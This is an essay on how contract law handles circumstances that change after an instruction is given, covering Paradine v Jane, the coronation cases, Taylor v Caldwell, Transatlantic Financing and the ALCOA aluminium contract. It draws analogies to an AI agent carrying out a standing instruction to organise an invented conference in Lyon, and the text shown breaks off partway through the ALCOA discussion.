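# When circumstances change after an instruction is given: legal doctrines and AI agents

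## The problem of instructions that outlast the situation they were written for

Contracts, wills, trusts and orders to agents (people who act on someone else's behalf) are instructions that one person gives and another carries out later. The interval can be a week or, for a charitable trust, more than a century. Circumstances can change so much in that time that following the words no longer achieves what the person wanted, or costs far more than anyone expected. Over centuries, courts have developed rules on when a duty ends and who may alter it. The same problem now arises with AI agents, which are programs built on language models that send messages, make bookings and spend money over days or months with little supervision.

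An instruction's author is the person or body that gave it: a party to a contract, the maker of a will, the founder of a trust, an employer, a user. A standing instruction is one that the author expects someone to carry out repeatedly, or over a long period, without hearing it again. A supervening event happens after the author gave the instruction and changes what carrying it out involves or achieves. The timing matters legally. *When Contract's Basic Assumptions Fail* (Dagan and Somech, 2021) explains that American courts treat a belief that was already false at signing as a mistake, which can allow the party it hurts to cancel the contract, while a false belief about the future can end duties that a party has yet to perform.

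In an invented example, a firm tells an AI agent in January to keep arranging the hall, coaches, printed programmes and catering for a 300-person conference in Lyon in September, and to spend no more than 90,000 euros. The firm is the author of this standing instruction, which contains nothing about rail strikes, a bankrupt caterer or a takeover of the firm.

### Why authors leave things out

An incomplete contract does not provide for every possible situation. Every long-lived contract is incomplete, partly because nobody can list everything that might happen. *Revolting Developments* (Wirtz 2012), a law review article on changed circumstances, cites the economist Paul Joskow's observation that the parties could in principle list wars, embargoes, new regulations, hyperinflation and the loss of a key supplier, each with its own consequence, but that an exhaustive list would be costly if not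 impossible to write.

Long lists also fail in practice. Many contracts contain a force majeure clause, which excuses a party when events outside its control prevent performance. In *Kel Kim*, a 1987 New York case that Wirtz recounts, the tenant of a roller-skating rink had promised to carry $1 million of liability insurance. Its insurer declined to renew for reasons unrelated to the tenant, and the tenant could not find the cover elsewhere. The lease's force majeure clause listed labour disputes, riots, war and bad weather, and ended with "other similar causes". The court held that such a clause ordinarily protects a party only against the events it names, and that the general words at the end cover only events of the same kind. The clause therefore did not cover the tenant's loss of insurance.

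Instructions also have gaps because drafting costs money. *Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2026) draws on a model by the economist Steven Shavell in which parties leave a term out when drafting it would cost more than it is likely to save. Suppose a lawyer charges 500 euros to draft a clause for an event that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a loss of 100,000 euros. The expected loss is only 100 euros, so even a party that has thought of the event does better to leave the clause out. Parties can save on drafting by using a loose standard such as "reasonable efforts", but somebody then has to work out what was reasonable after the event. A party may also hold back because repeatedly proposing clauses about disaster can make it look quick to sue. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield have made a similar argument about the objectives that designers give to AI systems.

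### Three kinds of silence

An instruction may not mention an event because its author never thought of it. Arbel and Hoffman count among such events the container ship *Ever Given* getting stuck across the Suez Canal, and ordinary storms that somebody should have expected.

The author may also have foreseen the event and left the response to be settled later. Contracts to buy companies often depend on whether the business has undergone a "material adverse change." The phrase is deliberately vague because the two sides could not agree on anything more exact. In other contracts, the parties expect a joint committee or a project manager to decide what to do if the event occurs.

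The author may instead have thought of the event and assigned its risk to someone, which can be done without naming the event. Union Carbide agreed to sell ethanol to Publicker Industries at a price that would rise with the cost of ethylene, its raw material, up to a fixed ceiling. Oil producers then restricted supply, and the cost of ethylene rose much faster than expected. In 1975 a federal court refused to release Union Carbide from the contract. According to Wirtz, the court reasoned that parties who put a ceiling on price increases must have meant the seller to bear any cost above it.

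A change is truly unforeseen only if the instruction's author never considered it. If the author allocated the risk of an event, the instruction already contains the answer, and the task is to find it. If the author postponed the question, somebody has reserved the decision, and an agent that supplies its own answer takes that decision away from them. If the author never considered the event, there is neither an answer nor a reserved decision, so someone has to work out what the instruction requires in a situation it was not written for. The Lyon order probably contains all three cases. The spending limit covers price rises whatever their cause, the menu has been left open, and nobody in January considered a burst pipe in the hall.

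Arbel and Hoffman use the phrase "true gap" differently, reserving it for cases where the parties disagreed and so had no common intention for a court to recover. If the parties only overlooked a situation, the rest of the document may still be good evidence of what they would have wanted. They also concede that the kinds of gap overlap, because failing to think of something can be redescribed as choosing not to find out. Lando, in *When should contract obligations be relieved under changed circumstances?*, goes further and suggests that drafting cost is a better foundation for the law than unawareness, since business people know that wars and pandemics happen. That seems right for events in general but less so for particular ones, since a firm can know that halls sometimes flood without having any view on what should happen if a particular hall does.

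### The older rule: a promise binds whatever happens

English judges once gave such distinctions little weight. In *Paradine v. Jane*, heard by the King's Bench in 1647, a landlord claimed three years' unpaid rent. The tenant answered that an army under Prince Rupert, a German prince fighting in the English Civil War, had driven him off the land and kept him off, so he had earned nothing from it. The court ruled against him. The judges reasoned that the law excuses a person who, through no fault of his own, cannot perform a duty the law itself imposes, but that a person who creates the duty by his own contract must perform regardless, "because he might have provided against it by his contract". A tenant who has promised to repair a house must therefore repair it even if lightning burns it down. The judges added that a tenant keeps any windfall from the land and so should also bear accidental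 losses.

In effect, the rule puts any risk the contract doesn't mention on the person who made the promise. It is predictable, and it lasted. In *Stees v. Leonard*, an 1874 Minnesota case, builders had twice put up three storeys on a site that turned out to be quicksand, and both times the building had collapsed. The court held them to the contract, even if they had to drain the whole site, and remarked that they could have made a qualified promise instead of an absolute one. Wirtz objects that this assumes too much about bargaining. An inexperienced builder does not know to ask for a protective clause, and an experienced one may find that the customer refuses it or wants too much in return.

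The opposing idea, that a change in circumstances can release someone from a promise, is older. Lando traces it to Cicero, who imagined a man leaving his sword with a friend while sane and asking for it back while mad. Cicero thought the friend would be wrong to return it. Medieval writers, including Thomas Aquinas, held that a promise depends on circumstances staying the same. The Dutch jurist Grotius rejected this as a general rule in 1625, but made an exception where the existing circumstances were plainly part of the reason for the promise. English courts began to soften *Paradine* in 1863 with *Taylor v. Caldwell*, which concerned a music hall that had burned down. The modern American test is close to Grotius's exception.

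### Basic assumptions

That test appears in the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a 1981 summary of American contract law that is not a statute but that many courts follow. One section covers events that make performance impracticable, and another covers events that defeat a party's main purpose in making the contract. Under both, the duty to perform ends if the event came after the contract was made, the party seeking release did not cause it, and it was "a basic assumption on which the contract was made" that the event would not happen. The duty continues if the contract's wording or the circumstances indicate that it should.

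A basic assumption is something both parties took for granted when they made the contract, whether or not they thought about it. *Impossibility, Impracticability, and Frustration* (Eisenberg, 2010) proposes a test for one. Both parties must have treated some circumstance as certain without saying so, and they must have been wrong. The court then considers whether the assumption's failure would have justified release if the contract had stated it. Suppose the Lyon hall burns down in August. In January, the firm and the hall's owner would both have accepted the line "provided the hall is still standing", and would have thought it too obvious to need writing. But the coach company would have rejected "provided coaches stay cheap", so that was not an assumption both parties shared.

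Dagan and Somech work through a harder set of cases from the COVID-19 pandemic, using a contract to manufacture industrial machinery. If demand collapses and the buyer no longer has a use for the machine, no basic assumption has failed, because the seller never shared the buyer's belief about what the machine was worth to the buyer. If the state forbids the manufacturer to operate, a basic assumption has failed, because both parties took it for granted that making the machine would be lawful. A limit on output that leaves the manufacturer unable to fulfil the order is close to an outright ban. Health rules that only make production more expensive are closer to the fall in demand, because neither party takes the other's profits for granted.

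Wirtz doubts that both parties should have to share the assumption. If they never discussed the matter, a court often cannot know what the other side had in mind, so he would put more weight on whether the party seeking release had assumed something reasonable. His doubt matters somewhat less for a one-sided instruction, such as a will or an order to an AI agent, where presumably only the author's assumptions count. Applying the *Restatement* test to such instructions is an inference, since the test concerns two parties with separate interests, and an AI agent booking coaches has no profit of its own to protect.

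### Foreseeability and the allocation of risk

Judges disagree about whether a party accepts the risk of an event it could have foreseen. In *Lloyd v. Murphy* (1944), the California Supreme Court inferred that the promisor had accepted the risk of a foreseeable event because the contract had no clause about it. This applies the rule in *Paradine* only to events that a sensible person would have expected. According to the *Restatement*, however, the parties may have contracted on the basic assumption that an event would not happen even if they had foreseen that it could.

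The D.C. Circuit's *Transatlantic Financing Corporation v. United States of America* (1966) falls between the two. This federal appeal concerned a ship that had to sail round Africa when the Suez Canal closed. The judges held that recognising a risk does not prove that the parties allocated it, because people leave known risks out of contracts when they cannot agree or, often, when they are "too busy". But they judged the shipowner's plea for relief more strictly because it had signed the contract during the Suez crisis and had shown itself willing to take abnormal risks.

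The *Restatement* view fits better with what is known about drafting costs. If it is sensible to leave an unlikely event out of a contract, its absence is weak evidence that anyone agreed to bear the risk of it. *Lloyd* still has some merit, because it gives a party who foresees trouble a reason to speak up early. An AI agent that reads in February that the Lyon hall may close for repairs is in that position and can raise the matter with little effort.

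Courts look at the circumstances as well as the contract's wording to decide which party took on a risk. When the manufacturer Wegematic sold the US government a computer it had advertised as revolutionary, and then could not build it on time, the court put the risk of engineering trouble on Wegematic. Courts also consider fault. A railroad that had agreed to pay for ten years' use of another company's Chicago station still owed the money after it handed its passenger trains to Amtrak, because giving up the trains was its own business decision. Some economists would put the risk on whichever party can insure against it more cheaply, but critics reply that one can usually make an equally good case for either side.

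### Four responses and three questions

Someone who holds an instruction when a supervening event occurs can carry on, stop, adapt the instruction, or ask. In *Paradine*, the party had to carry on. Stopping corresponds to discharge, which ends a duty that a party has not yet performed. Adapting means keeping the aim but changing the terms or the method. Asking refers the question to the instruction's author or someone else with authority over it, which in a contract usually means renegotiation.

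Reported cases give a lopsided picture of how often people choose each of these. Johnston's *An Economic Perspective on Contractual Excuse* (2025) found that courts rarely released parties from contracts because of pandemic restrictions on business, and that when they did, they relied on a force majeure clause rather than the general law. Givati, Kaplan and Listokin (2024) describe an extraordinary wave of renegotiation and loss sharing in the same period, without excessive litigation, though Lando considers the evidence on litigation inconclusive so far. These findings are compatible because a dispute reaches judgment only if the parties fail to settle it, so reported cases overrepresent people for whom asking did not work.

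Three questions help in choosing among the responses: what changed, whether the author could still be asked, and who had the power to decide. The first needs a precise answer. In the machinery contracts, for example, "the pandemic" covered both a ban on production and a fall in demand. The second and third need separate answers, because a party may be able to contact the author's office without reaching anyone who can change the contract. In the Suez case, the shipowner's representative contacted an employee of the US Department of Agriculture days after the canal closed to ask for instructions and extra payment. The employee replied that the government expected the ship to complete the voyage, that he did not think any more money was due, and that the owner was free to file a claim. The owner later conceded that the employee had no authority to bind the government.

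The Lyon agent could easily do the same. The firm is open all summer and somebody will answer a message. But the employee who typed the instruction in January may be able to approve a different caterer without having any say over the 90,000 euros.

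## The purpose disappears: the coronation cases of 1902 and 1903

The tenant in *Paradine* had to pay for land he could not use, while the court in *Taylor v. Caldwell* later released the owners of a music hall that had burned down. A harder case arises when a contract can still be performed but one side no longer has any reason to want it performed. English judges faced many such contracts after June 1902, when Edward VII fell ill two days before his coronation was due. People had hired rooms along the processional route, and boats for the naval review that was to follow, at prices nobody would pay on an ordinary day. The rooms and boats were still available. The doctrine of frustration of purpose grew out of these disputes. It ends a duty when performance is still possible but no longer serves the purpose both parties understood it to have.

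### The flat in Pall Mall

Paul Krell had a flat at 56A Pall Mall, on the route of the coronation processions. When he went abroad in March 1902, he left his solicitor a standing instruction to let it for up to six months, on whatever terms the solicitor thought proper. According to the Court of Appeal's decision in *Krell v. Henry* (1903), C. S. Henry saw a notice in the flat's windows on 17 June offering them for viewing the processions. The housekeeper told him how good the view would be, and he agreed to take the rooms for £75 on 26 and 27 June, the days planned for the processions.

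Two letters of 20 June made up the written contract. Henry declined to sign the form of agreement the solicitor had sent, but he enclosed a £25 deposit, promised to pay the other £50 on 24 June, and asked the solicitor to confirm that he would have the rooms "during the days (not the nights)". The solicitor confirmed it. Neither man mentioned the coronation. Early on 24 June, it was publicly announced that the processions would not take place on the appointed days. The King had an abdominal abscess, and the coronation was postponed to 9 August. Henry refused to pay the £50, and Krell sued him for it.

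Krell's barristers admitted that both sides had expected a procession and had set the price accordingly. But they argued that Krell could sell only the right to look out of his window, and that the risk of there being nothing to see passed to Henry with that right. They added that Krell could no longer let the rooms to anyone else, that Henry could have protected himself with a few words in his letter, and that releasing him would make Krell insure him against the cancellation without being paid for it. Henry's barristers replied that the price came to many thousands of pounds a year (£75 for two days is a yearly rate of over £13,000), and that nobody would have agreed to that except to see the procession.

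All three judges found for Henry. Lord Justice Vaughan Williams, who gave the main judgment, held that a court must first identify the substance of the contract, if necessary by inference from circumstances that both parties recognised. He then asked what the foundation of the contract was, whether the event prevented performance, and whether the parties could reasonably have had the event in mind when they made the contract. If the answers favour release, both parties are excused from any obligations they have not yet performed.

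The notice in the window and the conversation with the housekeeper showed that the procession was the foundation of the contract. Whether performance was prevented seems a harder question, since Henry could still have sat in the flat. Vaughan Williams reasoned that Krell had let rooms for viewing the procession, and by 26 June no rooms fit that description. He also held that Henry's promise to pay, though worded without conditions, had not been made with the procession's postponement in mind. On this view, broad wording is not evidence that the author considered every case the words cover.

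Lord Justice Romer agreed "with some doubt". He wondered whether the parties had really not considered that the procession might be cancelled, and whether Henry had taken that risk. He agreed anyway because he did not want to differ from his colleagues on a question of fact. His doubt is fair, because processions do get cancelled, and a person paying £75 for two days at a window has some reason to consider that.

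### The cab to Epsom

During the argument someone raised the case of a cabman hired for £10, a high price, to drive a passenger to Epsom on Derby Day. Vaughan Williams thought the passenger would still be bound if the race were called off. Any other cab would have done as well for the occasion, and the passenger could have insisted on going to Epsom anyway and told the cabman that the reason for the trip was none of his business. By contrast, if the King had died before the coronation, Henry could not have insisted on having Krell's rooms.

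Neither reason is quite satisfactory. Any other window with a good view of Pall Mall would presumably have suited Henry too, so the flat was replaceable. The claim that Henry could not have insisted on the rooms assumes the conclusion, because it is true only if the contract was for a view of the procession. A better distinction is what each seller was offering. A cabman offers to drive people to places, even when he charges more on Derby Day, while Krell used his notice to offer a view of the procession.

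### The boat at Spithead

Hutton hired the steamship *Cynthia* for 28 and 29 June 1902. His contract, unlike Henry's, gave its purposes as "viewing the naval review" and "a day's cruise round the fleet". The authorities cancelled the review, but the fleet stayed anchored at Spithead, off Portsmouth. Hutton had paid a £50 deposit and refused to pay the rest. He won at trial but lost on appeal in *Herne Bay Steam Boat Company v Hutton* (1903). Vaughan Williams accepted that Hutton had meant to take people to the review and then round the fleet, but held that the review was not the foundation of the contract.

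Lawyers have offered several explanations for why a man whose contract mentioned the royal event had to pay, while a man whose letters left it out did not.

One explanation is that the ships were still there. Lord Justice Stirling, who sat in both cases, thought that passengers might have been found who would pay to go round them. Some use nearly always survives, so the question is one of degree. Henry, for example, could have sat at the window and watched what the textbook writer Guenter Treitel called "an ordinary day's London traffic". The explanation can still stand, because people pay to see a fleet at anchor, but nobody takes a flat for two days, without the nights, to watch traffic.

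Hutton's plan to sell tickets is another possible explanation for the decision, but it is at most evidence that he, and not the boat company, had taken on the risk of poor ticket sales. A general rule that traders bear the risk of their own ventures would not fit the case of a man called Chandler, who planned to sell seats in a room he had hired in Pall Mall. The judges in his case still treated the lost procession as the end of the contract.

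The High Court's *Canary Wharf v. EMA* (2019) offers a newer explanation. Mr Justice Marcus Smith suggested imagining that the parties adjust the price to its market level after the event. If neither party could complain about the new deal, the payer has only made a bad bargain. A passenger who pays the ordinary fare to Epsom has nothing to complain about, and neither does Hutton if he pays the ordinary rate for a boat. But even with a large discount, Henry would have had no procession to watch. The judge added that a hotel room let at coronation prices would have been different from Krell's flat.

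A hotel guest who came to London only for the coronation doesn't want the room at the ordinary price either, so this test gives the intended answer only if we have already decided that the hotel was selling a bed and Krell was selling a view. The test seems more useful for checking that decision than for reaching it. Whether anyone wrote the purpose down explains very little about the two results, which follow fairly easily from what each seller had offered and the fact that the boat could still be used.

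### Section 265, element by element

Section 265 of the *Restatement* states the doctrine in one sentence. The doctrine mostly helps the party who is paying. That party can always hand over the money, so it cannot easily plead impracticability, the related excuse for performance that has become impossible or extremely burdensome.

The event must come after the contract. In *Griffith v. Brymer*, another coronation case, the parties agreed terms after the doctors had decided to operate on the King but before the public knew. The court treated that as a mistake about existing facts and held the contract void. The event must also defeat the party's "principal purpose", so losing one aim among several may not be enough. It must defeat that purpose "substantially". Hutton would have had a weak case on this point too, because he could still have run the cruise, though with fewer passengers and less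 profit.

The party seeking release must not be at fault, and Henry did not cause the King's abscess. The purpose may belong to only one party, but both must have assumed that the event would not happen, which is the basic assumption test again. The contract's language or the circumstances may still indicate that the party must perform. If Henry had promised in his letter to pay whether or not the King was crowned, he would have owed the £50.

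When all these elements are present, the party's "remaining duties to render performance" end. This rule covers only remaining duties, so it does not determine what happens to money already paid.

### Money already paid

Chandler hired a first-floor room at 7 Pall Mall from Webster for £141 15s, payable before the procession. He had paid £100 when the King fell ill. He sued to recover it, and Webster claimed the remaining £41 15s. In *Chandler v. Webster* (1904), the Court of Appeal held that frustration released the parties only from obligations that had not yet fallen due, so Chandler could not recover the £100 and still owed the balance, which was already due.

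Chandler therefore paid £141 15s for nothing, while Henry, in the same street and for the same procession, lost only his £25 deposit. The reason was timing. Henry's balance was due on 24 June, and the Court of Appeal reasoned that he had the whole of that day to pay it. The announcement came early that morning, so the £50 had never become a debt. Had he promised it for the 23rd he would apparently have owed it. (The trial judge had also awarded him his deposit back, but he dropped that claim on appeal.)

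This was a poor way to divide a loss that neither side had caused. In 1942 the House of Lords overruled *Chandler* and allowed a payer to recover the money, but only if the payer had received nothing in return. Parliament went further with the Law Reform (Frustrated Contracts) Act 1943, which lets a payer recover money paid before the event and cancels any payment that was due before it but not made. If the recipient has spent money on the contract, the court may allow a just sum for those expenses, up to the amount paid or payable before the event. A party who has received a valuable benefit other than money may have to pay for it. The parties can agree on different rules.

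Suppose Webster had spent £30 preparing the room. A court applying the Act could let him keep up to £30 of the £100, and Chandler would get back at least £70 and owe nothing more. The judge has discretion over how much Webster keeps. In *Gamerco v. ICM*, which concerned a cancelled series of concerts, the promoter got back a prepayment of $412,500 although both sides had already begun work.

After a decision to stop, the parties therefore still have to work out who bears the cost of what they did before the event. The answer may depend on payment dates they chose for other reasons.

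### How narrow the doctrine is today

The European Medicines Agency, which evaluates medicines for the EU, had a 25-year lease on offices in Canary Wharf, London, that ran until 2039 and gave it no right to leave early. In August 2017 it told the landlord that it would treat Britain's departure from the EU as frustrating the lease. An EU regulation then required it to move to Amsterdam. Its London rent and service charges were about 17.7 million euros in 2017, roughly 14 per cent of its staff budget, and it might now have to pay for two headquarters.

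The judge rejected the landlord's argument that the parties' common purpose was whatever the lease, properly interpreted, provided for. He held that a court may also consider expectations the parties shared, including ones that emerge only from their negotiations. But the change must make performance "radically different" from what they undertook, and extra expense is not enough.

The agency lost on the facts. Its lease had long and careful provisions for assigning or subletting the building, so both sides had considered that it might leave. The landlord had refused its request for a right to end the lease early, but gave it a generous rent package because the lease was long. The judge concluded that the two sides had competing interests and had never shared the purpose of housing the agency there for 25 years. The law firm Freshfields quoted his conclusion that the agency "remains obliged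 to perform its obligations under the Lease".

The High Court of Justice's reasoning depended partly on how the event was described. The court accepted that when the parties committed themselves in August 2011, Britain's departure from the EU was foreseeable only as a theoretical possibility. But the event could also be described as an involuntary need to leave the building, and over 25 years that was foreseeable. Almost anything is foreseeable if described broadly enough, and Henry would have lost too if the question had been whether it was foreseeable that a public event might not go ahead. The broad description is justified in the agency's case because the lease itself dealt with leaving the building, while Henry's letters contained nothing comparable.

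The agency also argued that EU law would bar it from using the building at all. The judge disagreed. He added that even if the agency were right, the EU could have softened the effects when it ordered the move, but did not. The frustration would therefore be "self-induced", meaning that the party relying on it had some control over the event or its consequences. He treated the agency and the EU as one for this purpose, which seems harsh because the agency does not write EU regulations.

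The judgment also revisits a First World War case about an Austrian who rented a flat in an English seaside town. An order barred enemy aliens from living there, but he still owed the rent because he could sublet the flat or lend it to friends. The event must take away all or substantially all of the benefit, and a tenant who can let someone else use the flat keeps much of it.

That helps to explain *UMNV 205–207 Newbury, LLC v. Caffé Nero Americas Inc*, a Massachusetts Superior Court decision and one of the few pandemic cases that a tenant won. The lease allowed the tenant to run only a "Caffé Nero themed café". In March 2020 the state's governor barred restaurants from letting customers eat or drink on the premises. Caffé Nero closed the shop and stopped paying rent, and the landlord ended the lease and sued to evict Caffé Nero. The law firm Nixon Peabody (2021) says the landlord was unwilling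 to negotiate. On 8 February 2021 the court held that frustration of purpose excused the rent for as long as the ban on indoor dining lasted. *Frustration of Purpose* (Vetstein, 2021) puts that period at nearly three months.

In England frustration ends a contract automatically and for good, but the Massachusetts court in effect suspended the duty to pay and left the rest of the lease alone. This suits a long-running arrangement better. Nakamura, in *UMNV 205-207 Newbury, LLC v. Caffé Nero Americas, Inc*, gives the length of the lease as 15 years from 2017, so the ban covered less than two per cent of the term, and it would have been odd to end the whole lease over that.

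The law firm Hunton's *Massachusetts Court* reports that Caffé Nero won in narrow circumstances and that courts had so far "by and large" rejected such defences. This fits Johnston's findings on the pandemic cases. A tenant who can sell other goods, sublet, or trade at a lower profit is in a position closer to Hutton's than to Henry's.

### The conference moves online

Suppose the firm hired the hall in February for 30,000 euros, has paid 10,000, and owes the other 20,000 on 1 September. In August it decides to hold the Lyon conference online, but its AI agent still has the January instruction. Applying these cases to an AI agent is an inference from the judges' reasoning, and a French court might reach its answer by a different route.

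The agent has a good reason to stop spending. The strict conditions that Henry had to meet protect the other party to a contract, and the firm's instruction has no such party. Only the firm's purpose matters, and no coach company loses a bargain if the agent never places the order. As soon as the agent learns that nobody is travelling to Lyon, it should hold the orders for coaches, programmes and food and tell the firm it has done so.

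The hall is different because the firm already has a contract with its owner. The firm chose to go online, so it can hardly claim to be without fault, and the owner can still provide exactly what it promised. Under the English and American rules, the firm would owe the remaining 20,000 euros unless the contract lets it cancel. An agent that withheld the payment because the conference had moved online would put the firm in breach. It would do better to find the cancellation terms, work out what each option costs, and ask someone with authority over the contract. If the state had banned large gatherings, the firm would have a better case, particularly if the owner had let the hall solely for this conference. Even then, the agent should not withhold the money based on its own legal opinion.

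Suppose the firm had also planned a dinner for forty of its staff in the hall that evening, and the dinner is going ahead. The firm's already weak case for release becomes weaker, since the hall still fully serves one of its two purposes. The agent's task changes too. It should keep the hall, drop the coaches and cut the catering order from 300 to 40.

The agent may not know about the dinner. The employee who typed the instruction in January had no particular reason to mention it, just as Henry and the solicitor had none to mention the King. The agent may find it in a calendar or an email thread, or may learn of it only by asking. The agent can restart a print order it has put on hold, but another customer may have taken the hall by the time somebody mentions the dinner.

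## Higher costs and lost means of performance: the Suez Canal and the aluminium contract

Henry wanted to be released because he no longer had any use for Krell's flat. A party that has to deliver something usually wants to be released because the means of providing it have gone or become much more expensive, even though the other side still wants it. The excuse for such cases is impracticability, which in England began with a case about a fire.

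### The burned music hall

In May 1861 the proprietors of the Surrey Gardens and Music Hall, in Newington, agreed to let a group of promoters use the place for £100 a day on four days that summer, with a concert and a fête planned for each day. A fire that was nobody's fault destroyed the hall before the first concert, and the promoters sued for what they had spent on advertising and preparations.

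In *Taylor v Caldwell* (1863), Blackburn accepted the rule in *Paradine* for unconditional promises, but held that some promises carry an unwritten condition. If the parties must have known from the start that performance depended on a particular thing continuing to exist, the law excuses them both when that thing perishes without their fault. He drew on cases in which judges had already accepted this without saying so. A man who borrows a horse and promises to return it owes nothing if the horse falls ill and dies, even though his promise contains no exception for death. Likewise, a father who promises that his son will serve a seven-year apprenticeship does not pay damages if the boy dies in the third year.

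He justified the condition by saying that most people who make such contracts would agree to it if somebody pointed it out to them. Eisenberg's test for a basic assumption is similar. Under the condition, the promoters owed no rent and the proprietors owed no damages, so the promoters bore the cost of their own advertising.

The excuse is easy to apply when a contract depends on one particular hall, but harder when only the usual way of doing the job is gone and a more expensive way remains.

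### The wheat ship and the closed canal

The steamship *Christos* left Galveston, Texas, on 27 October 1956 with a full cargo of wheat for Bandar Shapur, Iran. The US government had chartered the voyage from the ship's operator, Transatlantic Financing Corporation, for $305,842.92. The charter specified the ports but not the route. The usual route was through the Suez Canal, which Egypt had nationalised in July. Israel invaded Egypt on 29 October, Britain and France invaded the canal zone on 31 October, and Egypt blocked the canal with sunken vessels on 2 November. The *Christos* went round the Cape of Good Hope instead and arrived on 30 December.

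The diversion added about 3,000 miles, or 30 per cent, to a voyage of 10,000 miles. It also added eighteen days, according to Watson (2026), in *Contracts, Cold War, and Foreign Policy*. Transatlantic put the extra expense at $43,972, which was 14.4 per cent of the contract price.

The company argued that under shipping law, a charter that doesn't specify a route implies the customary one. It claimed that it had therefore promised a voyage via Suez, that this voyage had become impossible, and that the government owed it separate payment for the separate service of sailing around the Cape.

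In *Transatlantic Financing Corp. v. United States*, Judge J. Skelly Wright (1966) set out three requirements for such claims. First, something unexpected must have happened. Second, the risk of that event must not have been assigned to either party by agreement or custom. Third, the event must have made performance "commercially impracticable", meaning possible only at an excessive and unreasonable cost.

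The closure of the canal satisfied the first step, because both sides had expected the ship to go that way. On the second step, the judge found nothing in the charter or in trade custom that settled who bore the risk of closure. The claim failed on the third step. The wheat could stand the longer, hotter route, and the ship and crew were fit to sail it. Shipowners were at least as able as the government to insure against war, and better placed to estimate the cost of a detour. The only remaining ground was the extra $43,972, and the judge thought the gap between the expected cost and the cost of the alternative had to be bigger for the claim to succeed, at least where the carrier had accepted some abnormal risk.

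The point about insurance fits awkwardly into the third step because it concerns who should bear the risk, which the second step was supposed to settle, and has no bearing on whether the detour was practicable. Wright's statement of the second step covers only agreement and custom, so a court that finds neither needs another reason for choosing between the parties.

He also found a flaw in the company's claim. If the contract had become impossible to perform, it was at an end, and the company should have given up the agreed price and claimed the fair value of the whole voyage. Instead, it wanted to keep the agreed price and have the government pay for the detour as well. He suspected that it wanted to keep the price because it was a favourable one.

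Watson argues that foreign policy helps explain the ruling. The wheat was probably part of a food aid programme that the American government used to exert influence in Iran during the Cold War, and the ruling suited the government's aims. The court never mentions this in its opinion. The argument is useful as history, but it isn't needed to explain the result, since most other courts that considered the closure of the canal had also refused relief. By November 2025 a legal database listed 2,031 references to the decision.

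### How large an increase is enough

Section 261 of the *Restatement* covers impracticability. Its conditions are the same as those for frustration of purpose, except that the event must make a party's own performance impracticable. According to the commentary, this includes "extreme and unreasonable difficulty, expense, injury, or loss". Higher costs for wages, materials or construction do not qualify unless the increase is "well beyond the normal range", because a fixed price is meant to cover that kind of risk.

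Section 2-615 of the Uniform Commercial Code, the statute on sales of goods that nearly every American state has adopted, gives sellers a similar excuse. It also excuses a seller whose performance becomes impracticable because the seller is obeying a government order in good faith. Under the official comments, higher cost alone is no excuse unless an unforeseen event "alters the essential nature of the performance". A rise or fall in the market is not an excuse by itself. A severe shortage caused by war, an embargo or the unexpected shutdown of a major source of supply can be an excuse if it sharply raises the seller's costs or cuts off its supplies.

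A seller who qualifies for the excuse still has duties under the section. It must notify the buyer in good time of a delay or a failure to deliver, and if it can still supply part of what it owes, it must share that part fairly among its customers.

Neither text gives a percentage. In the ethanol case, Union Carbide's costs rose from 21.2 to 37.2 cents a gallon, about 75 per cent, while its price was capped at 26.5 cents. The judge said he knew of no case in which an increase below 100 per cent had made a seller's performance impracticable. By contrast, in *Mineral Park v. Howard*, a California decision of 1916, the court excused a bridge contractor that had promised to take all its gravel from one piece of land. Much of the remaining gravel lay under water, where digging it out would have cost ten or twelve times the usual amount.

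The range between those cases is wide, and the size of the cost increase isn't the only thing that matters. Lando compares a 1953 decision that refused relief for a steel shortage during the Korean War with a 1987 decision that granted relief after the US government withdrew a promise to reprocess nuclear fuel. Lando can find no clear reason for the different outcomes.

Tariffs, which the United States increased sharply in 2025, pose the same difficulty. An importer may argue that a tariff is a government order and so falls within section 2-615. But the goods can still enter if the tariff is paid, so the importer still has to show that paying it is impracticable. If a 25 per cent tariff applies to a part that makes up 40 per cent of a seller's costs, those costs rise by 10 per cent, less than in *Transatlantic*. For about a month in the spring of 2025, the American rate on most Chinese goods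 was 145 per cent, which would more than double the cost of importing them. A seller facing that rate had a better argument, but perhaps only for delivering late, because the rate soon fell. A seller who signed after the government had announced its tariff plans is in much the same position as Transatlantic, which signed during the Suez crisis.

Courts had already been strict about losses that came from trade policy. In *Hemlock v. SolarWorld* (2017), a federal appeals court held a German solar company to long-term contracts for polysilicon, the raw material of solar cells, after the market price collapsed. The company blamed the collapse on Chinese subsidies, but it had agreed to fixed prices and quantities and owed nearly $800 million.

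### The aluminium contract

*Aluminum Co. of America v. Essex Group, Inc.* (Teitelbaum, 1980) is the best-known American decision to grant relief for higher costs. In December 1967 the Aluminum Company of America (ALCOA) agreed to smelt alumina, a powder refined from ore, into aluminium for Essex, a wire maker. The contract ran to the end of 1983, and Essex could extend it to 1988.

The price started at 15 cents a pound. Four cents were fixed, five followed an index of construction costs, three followed ALCOA's wage rates at its Indiana works, and three followed the government's wholesale price index for industrial goods, which was meant to track ALCOA's costs other than labour. Essex also obtained a ceiling on the whole price, at 65 per cent of a published market price for aluminium. The economist Alan Greenspan, who later headed the Federal Reserve, helped ALCOA with the formula, and both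 companies checked how the indices had behaved in the past. ALCOA aimed to earn about four cents a pound, and both companies could foresee its profit varying between one cent and seven.

The formula worked until 1973. Smelting uses a great deal of electricity, and the oil producers' price increases, together with the cost of new pollution controls, pushed electricity up much faster than industrial goods in general. The figures come from Teitelbaum:

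| Year | Wholesale price index (1967 = 100) | ALCOA's non-labour cost, cents per pound | ALCOA's profit or loss, cents per pound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | 102.5 | 4.4 | 5.8 |
| 1973 | 125.9 | 5.8 | 4.5 |
| 1975 | 171.5 | 11.5 | 0.2 |
| 1978 | 209.4 | 22.7 | −10.5 |

By 1978 the three cents tied to the index had grown to about 6.3 cents, while the costs they were meant to follow had increased fivefold since 1968. ALCOA lost $8.6 million on the contract that year. Essex had more metal than it needed, and in June 1979 it was reselling some of it at a gross profit of about 37 cents a pound.

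The judge accepted that ALCOA would lose more than $75 million over the rest of the term if nothing changed. He also accepted that it would lose more than $60 million over the whole contract, after subtracting the profits from the early years.

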